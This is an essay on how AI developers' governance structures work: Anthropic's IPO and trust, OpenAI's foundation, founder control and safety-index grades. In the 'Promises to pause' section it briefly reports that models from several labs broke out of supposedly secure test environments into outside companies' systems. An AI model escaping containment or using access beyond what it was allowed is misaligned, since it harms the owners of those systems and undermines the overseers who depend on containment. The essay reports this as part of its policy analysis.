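Investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares. On 18 November the company priced them at $83, above the expected range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*). The shares opened the next day at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They ended the second day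 at $88.91, 7% above the offer price.

Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares this with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale to seven companies. The banks that ran the offering also used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion.

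The private sale is weaker evidence of investors' confidence than the public one. Five of the seven buyers, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they had a reason besides investment returns to want it well funded. Zinner notes that $12.5 billion of the money, from Google and the chipmaker AMD, counted towards financing they had already agreed to provide. Suppliers also have contracts, which can protect them even if they have no vote.

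The public offering is also limited evidence of how investors in general viewed the trust. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, including the banks' extra shares, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That was roughly 6% of the company, so investors who disliked the trust could stay out and the price would still reflect what keener buyers were willing to pay.

### Why did investors buy?

Perhaps investors accept mission governance. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's founders think safety and commercial success go together, and an investor who agrees may see the trust as harmless or even useful. Investors have also become used to owning shares without much say. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies of this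 kind have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But in most of those companies the people with the extra votes were founders, who grow richer when the shares rise, so Ritter's figures don't measure how investors feel about trustees with no financial stake.

Some professionals expected the mission to affect the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. The research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 before the filing but thought the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. One of its open questions was whether the trust would survive.

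Another possibility is that investors expect the trust never to stop anything profitable. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who doubted in 2023 that clever structures could restrain the profit motive, described to NPR how this might happen. In his scenario, the trustees' directors want to delay a powerful model for a few months of extra tests, and the founders and employees "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise its rights. Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, so the founders and employees in Tallarita's scenario are much like the people who defeated OpenAI's board, but with far more money at stake.

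It is also unclear who would make such a decision. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

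On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. An investor who believed him should have expected some lost sales. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down substantially unless the rest of the industry does. If everyone slows down together, Anthropic's shareholders lose much less than if it stopped alone.

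The remaining explanation is that investors do dislike the structure but care far more about growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, and some commentators called this a disappointment. If investors took 10% off the price because of the trust, and the price otherwise kept pace with revenue, growth at that rate would make up the discount in less than a month. A 30% discount would take about a quarter.

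A discount could therefore be very large in dollars without showing up in the first two days of trading. If the trust reduced Anthropic's valuation by 10%, to $1.5 trillion, it cost existing shareholders about $167 billion, more than Anthropic raised in the offering.

Growth is the safest of these explanations because it holds whatever investors think of the trust. It is also plausible that investors expect the trust never to constrain the company, given who can dissolve it. There is the least evidence that investors willingly accept the trust's constraints, though some surely do. If the share price fell by much more than the delayed sales were worth on the day the trust's directors first held back a profitable model, investors had probably been assuming that the directors would never do so.

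Investors may also have more influence later than they had in November. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September. It can easily cover that year, since by Mowshowitz's reading it had about $131 billion on hand even before the offering. Having that much cash should make a delayed release easier to afford, as Amodei argued when he said the listing strengthened the company's resolve. But the cash covers only about a quarter of the total commitments. Anthropic will need to keep increasing its revenue or raise more money, and Tallarita expects shareholders to press the company if safety decisions hurt the share price. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) likewise advised investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed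 revenue target.

### Disclosure before OpenAI lists

OpenAI filed preliminary papers to go public in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic did. Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, and by late November it still had not gone public.

In July EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose all the risks in its governance before listing its shares. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar argued that the SEC had a duty to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI disclosed those risks. The SEC was then proposing to require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations, and OpenAI's valuation could be as high as $1 trillion.

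The two campaigners thought many investors would be surprised to learn that a charity controls OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors through its Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake, so it could sell the whole stake and keep that power. Directors must ignore shareholders' returns when making decisions about "safety and security", but OpenAI's articles don't define the phrase.

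The possibility that the Foundation will sell its stake deserves more attention. At present it would lose a great deal of money if it damaged the company, which should reassure investors and worry people who want it to be strict. After a sale it would have the same power but much less to lose, which would put it closer to the position of the 2023 board. OpenAI's agreement with California is already public, but the board resolution on the safety committee's powers is not, and a buyer would want to read it. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who wrote about OpenAI's nonprofit after the crisis, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

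Anthropic's case suggests that a stock market listing can make a company disclose some of its governance terms. On 22 October, the trust's terms were still largely secret while Anthropic was courting investors, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz. Four days later, a public filing listed the trust's main powers on its cover.

But fuller disclosure might not help the mission. The coalition wants the Foundation to act as a genuine charity and is asking a regulator to warn investors about how such a charity could hurt them. If the warnings lowered the share price, OpenAI would have a reason to weaken the Foundation. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) in June that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure kept it from listing at a reasonable valuation.

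## Whether shareholder governance is safer, and for whom

Share prices reflect what investors expect to gain or lose. They leave out most of what might happen to people who own no shares, so demand for Anthropic's stock does not indicate whether its structure protects the public.

Calling shareholder governance safer might mean that it protects investors' money, keeps the company alive, or protects everyone else. A structure can do one without the others. Investors can make a fortune when a company sells itself and disappears, and a company can prosper for decades while harming people who have no say in it. Critics in 2023 mostly complained that OpenAI's directors had endangered the company and its investors. Whether a board chosen by shareholders would have been safer for the public is a separate and harder question.

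### A gamble that pays only for shareholders

Suppose an AI company worth $850 billion must decide whether to release a new model. (The figures are invented.) The release would earn $10 billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model will destroy the company and do $5 trillion of harm to other people. Because shareholders have limited liability, they can lose no more than their shares. Their expected loss is 1% of $850 billion, or $8.5 billion, so they can expect to profit from the release even though the expected harm to everyone else is $50 billion.

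Directors who think only of shareholders should therefore release the model if the chance of disaster is below about 1.2%, but if they also counted the harm to others, the threshold would be about 0.2%. When the chance is between those two figures, honest and competent directors who answer fully to shareholders will release the model even though doing so is bad for the public. Courts could order the company to pay for the damage, but it can't pay more than it has.

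Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the whole problem of AI safety as "one giant negative externality".

The example leaves out customers, who often value a product at more than they pay for it. If this model were worth $50 billion more to them than they paid, the release would be just about worth the risk for society as a whole. The example also assumes that shareholders own nothing else. Many are funds with stakes in thousands of companies, and a $5 trillion disaster would hurt those companies too, so these funds might want more caution than they would if they cared only about this company's share price. Founders and employees with most of their wealth in the company have less of this incentive to be cautious.

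Defenders of ordinary boards can fairly reply that real directors don't know the correct odds. Suppose the true chance of disaster is one in 10,000, but a board of trustees believes it is one in 100. The expected harm to others is then only $500 million, but the trustees block the release, which costs the company $10 billion and deprives its customers of something useful. If nobody can remove the trustees, they may repeat the mistake for years. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, who are sympathetic to mission boards, accept that a nonprofit may be too cautious and may have "a severe accountability problem".

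Shareholder votes are much better at correcting too much caution than too little, because shareholders have a reason to correct only the mistakes that cost them money. They would notice the missing $10 billion and could replace the directors. But if the directors had instead underestimated the risk, believing it was one in 10,000 when it was one in 100, shareholders would see a profitable release and probably re-elect them. Even a shareholder who knew the true odds would gain on average from the release.

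### What Delaware law lets ordinary directors do

The directors in the example would not have to release the model. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that the prevailing norm there is that directors should maximise shareholders' wealth when safety and profit conflict. But Delaware's courts apply the business judgment rule, under which they rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and no personal stake. If a board held a model back because it feared lawsuits, new regulation or damage to the company's reputation, a shareholder who sued would very likely lose.

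So the law allows a good deal of caution, and the stronger pressure comes from the elections and share-based pay that Bebchuk and Tallarita described.

The law becomes much stricter when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter in an interview for Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, turning him down would have been "against their fiduciary duties" because he had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have had to consider more than the price.

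An AI company with ordinary directors could end up in the same position. Its directors might spend years building careful habits and then have to sell to a bidder who planned to abandon those habits. This is close to the takeover in Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift, except that here the directors' legal duties push in the same direction as the shareholders' greed.

Becoming a public benefit corporation helps only a little with this problem. Shareholders still elect the directors unless the company arranges otherwise, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein think such a company can use the public benefit as a pretext for pursuing profit. There is also little experience to go on. Ortutay's publicly traded examples are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, and none of their products could cause a $5 trillion disaster.

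### Companies that foundations control

There is far more experience with companies owned by foundations. Thomsen and Kavadis list Bosch, Rolex, Carlsberg, Ikea, Hershey and India's Tata Group as examples in *Enterprise Foundations*. These foundations typically have self-perpetuating boards. If directors who answer to nobody tend to ruin companies, these companies should be doing badly.

In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) compared the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. He was surprised to find that foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those owned by individuals or scattered shareholders. Denmark is a good place for such comparisons because it has enough foundation-owned companies for statistical work, as *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* points out. These companies also change owners less often, borrow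 more cautiously and survive at higher rates than other Danish companies.

The usual explanation is that foundations are patient owners. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) describes them as caring more about a company's survival than about short-term gains or dividends. McDonnell and Rozenshtein call the overall evidence "mixed but fairly positive" and add that foundation-owned companies often seem to take somewhat less risk.

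Fewer studies examine how such companies treat the public. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a comparison of companies in 28 countries. The foundation-owned ones scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings and stayed financially competitive. These ratings mostly reflect things like emissions, labour practices and disclosure, so they are a poor guide to how a board would handle a small chance of catastrophe.

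None of this proves that foundations make companies better. Founders are more likely to leave a foundation a thriving company than a failing one, and the thriving company might have done just as well under other owners. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) is favourable to foundation ownership overall, but warns that it depends on good governance "that cannot be taken for granted".

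#### The sale of Hershey

Survival can also be expensive for shareholders. A charitable trust that supports a school for children controls the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would sell the controlling stake to diversify the trust's investments, and the share price rose 25%, from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it would harm the local community, and obtained a preliminary injunction against it. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the shares fell to $65.00.

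Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used this episode to measure how much the trust's control was costing investors. They ran an event study, which compares a share's price movements after a piece of news with the movements expected from the rest of the market. They estimate that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and they conclude that society as a whole was also worse off.

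Their first conclusion is easier to accept than their second. A share price doesn't reflect what a town loses when a new owner closes a factory, and a buyer might offer more for a company because it expects to cut jobs. But the school owned much of the stock, so a charity bore a large part of the loss.

The Hershey episode is awkward for both sides of the argument about mission boards. The trustees answered to no shareholder, yet they wanted to sell for a high price, so they were hardly guardians who ignored money. The official who was supposed to supervise the charity stopped them, apparently for the sake of neighbours and perhaps voters rather than the school. Attorneys general defended OpenAI's mission in 2025, but Hershey's case shows that they may also have aims of their own.

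The Hershey case also shows how far investors' interests can diverge from a company's survival. Hershey's shareholders would have gained a quarter from a sale, and the company is still independent 24 years later partly because they didn't get one.

#### Why these cases may not carry over to AI

Fried and Reiter think investors in OpenAI should not be reassured by the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. Hershey's trustees control about 80% of the votes, but they have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach it by choosing directors who sacrificed profit for some other cause. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four stated aims. One is to give the company a stable basis, which it does by keeping control. The others, such as medical research and diabetes care in hospitals, all cost money that the company has to earn. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast,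 may have to stop the company from doing something lucrative.

This is a convincing reason to expect more conflict at OpenAI, but it also narrows Fried and Reiter's theory. Nobody can vote out the people who run Danish foundations either, and the foundations' companies do well, so a lack of accountability to shareholders isn't enough to cause trouble. On this evidence, the danger comes from combining that lack of accountability with a mission that conflicts with profit and whose progress nobody can measure.

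OpenAI has also moved some way towards the Danish model, because its Foundation now has a large stake in the company's profits. That should make investors safer, but it makes the Foundation less likely to refuse a gamble like the one in the invented example.

### Founders with most of the votes

People who concluded from the 2023 crisis that AI companies should have ordinary boards usually had shareholder governance in mind. Few leading AI developers in the United States work that way. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all other Meta shareholders combined. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Outside investors in these companies can complain or sell their shares, but they have little chance of removing the person in charge.

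The history of xAI shows how easily a founder can change a company's purpose. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit in March 2023, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's form of company with a public purpose) the next month, and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, it was still describing itself as a benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Nobody outside xAI had to approve the change, whereas OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure.

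Anthropic combines a mission body, its trust, with founder control. The founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary vote and, according to Ortutay, are also likely to control the committee whose consent the trust needs to appoint or remove its fourth director. Gadinis concluded that the trust "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board. OpenAI is the only one of the five developers discussed here where no founder has special votes.

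Founder control addresses one complaint about OpenAI's old board, since a founder with a fortune in shares has a great deal to lose, but it doesn't address the complaint about accountability. If directors are dangerous when nobody can remove them, so is a founder, who is also one person instead of four or six. A founder may also bear only a small part of the losses from a mistake. Someone with 10% of the shares and 55% of the votes would lose $85 billion if the company in the example failed, while other investors would lose $765 billion and the public would lose $5 trillion.

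A founder who worried about AI could be more cautious than shareholders would like, and nobody could stop that either. Whether this makes the public safer depends on the founder. Khosla argued in 2023 that the benefits of good founders outweigh the risks of bad ones, but he was thinking of companies that could harm mainly their own investors.

Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, and neither has a founder who can outvote the other shareholders. They would be the natural companies to compare with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Future of Life Institute's index, the fullest public comparison of AI developers' safety practices, does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

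### How the developers score on safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, up to 3 June. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies in six areas, weighting the headings as they liked. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, with an A worth 4.0.

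| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses most directors | Overall grade | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | The trust, with outside consent for one seat | C+ (2.66) | B |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation | C (2.28) | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a for-profit company | Shareholders, with about half the votes held by two founders | C (2.01) | C- |
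| Meta | For-profit company | Mark Zuckerberg | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit company | Elon Musk | F (0.65) | F |

The two companies with mission bodies came first and second. The other four companies in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, are all for-profits, and none scored higher than a D-.

This result is partly circular, because Anthropic and OpenAI earned some of their marks for having the structures whose value is in dispute. One of the four headings under governance is the company's legal structure, and the experts were to consider whether it includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. But the ranking is the same without governance. The letter grades in the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI.

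Companies also score higher on the index for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A critic could fairly object that these criteria measure agreement with the institute as much as safety. Because the staff relied mainly on public documents, a company that writes a lot about safety may look better than one that does as much safety work but publishes less.

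The gaps between the scores matter more than their order. Google DeepMind scored only 0.27 below OpenAI but 1.36 above xAI, although founders have great power over the parent companies of both Google DeepMind and xAI. If legal form explained most of the difference in safety, Google DeepMind's score should be closer to xAI's than to OpenAI's.

The experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for their plans to control AI that might match or exceed human abilities, the subject closest to both companies' missions. Google DeepMind got a D and everyone else got an F. Having a mission body may have helped Anthropic and OpenAI a little, but their marks were still poor.

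#### Promises to pause

The structures made even less difference to what companies did under pressure from competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, but now promised only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. One of the experts thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", presumably because people had expected Anthropic to be the last to weaken its commitments.

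McDonnell and Rozenshtein predicted something like this in 2024. For-profit competitors can often offer investors higher returns and engineers better pay. A mission company can keep up by behaving more like them, but that weakens the case for its special structure. The weakened pledges fit well with Lévesque's conclusion that leading AI companies all end up following the market.

The experts found that the companies differed in who could stop a release. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body, if any, could halt one without the executives' agreement. Meta's safety framework gave its board no power over releases, and xAI's didn't specify who had the authority to decide or who would oversee the decision. OpenAI's executives could override the staff group that advises them on safety, but the Foundation's committee still has the power to halt a release. A mission structure seems most likely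 to help here, because it gives somebody other than the chief executive a clear right to stop a release.

That right did not prevent the most alarming failures of 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into outside companies' systems from supposedly secure environments. Meta and Google confirmed that some of their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

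#### Why the comparison can't isolate structure

Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they designed its trust. If the company is safer than Meta, the reason may be the trust, or it may be the founders, who would have run a for-profit company carefully too. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need companies with similar founders and different structures, or the reverse, and enough of them for other differences to average out. Only two AI developers of this size have mission bodies. They also differ in age and sources of revenue from Google and Meta, which can pay for AI out of enormous advertising businesses.

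Tracking one company's score over time doesn't help much either. Meta rose from a D to a D+ between the index's last two editions while Zuckerberg kept control, so a score can improve without a change in structure. xAI fell from a D to an F after SpaceX bought it, but xAI had already stopped being a benefit corporation, and Musk was in charge before and after the purchase.

The index also measures practices rather than the disasters the public cares about. A governance structure that mattered only in an emergency might make no visible difference for years. OpenAI's 2023 crisis is still the closest thing to a test of such a structure, but the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model.

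### A safety committee required by law

If a board's structure matters most under competitive pressure, a law that covers every competitor might work better than one company's private arrangement. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. They think OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI adopted unusual structures to address safety, but created built-in conflicts by doing so. A mandatory committee would make someone on every board responsible for safety without putting a charity or trust in charge of the company.

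This has advantages over both remedies proposed in 2023. Investors could keep their votes, and a careful company would lose less ground to careless ones. A standing committee would also deal with safety routinely, so directors would be less likely to face their first serious disagreement with a chief executive during a crisis.

But the committee's members would still be directors, and at most companies shareholders or a founder would choose them. In the invented example, a diligent safety committee could correctly estimate the risk at 1% and still approve the release because it is good for shareholders. To change that, the law would have to require the committee to count harm to the public, as OpenAI's certificate of incorporation now does on safety and security, and would have to protect members from dismissal for doing so. The rule would then create a small mission board inside every company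 and raise the same questions about who chooses its members and who can remove them.

A rule for startups also would not cover Google or Meta. American corporate law is mostly state law, so a company that disliked one state's rule could incorporate in another. Some scholars prefer a federal charter for this reason.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting employees, AI safety organisations or the government choose a few directors, though the government would not get a majority. They also suggest lighter regulation or preference in government contracts for companies with stronger governance, which would offset some of the cost of being careful. A single government director could not outvote the others but could warn regulators about a danger in time for them to act. This assumes the government wants such warnings, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein caution that governments in a military race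 over AI may become the most dangerous actors.
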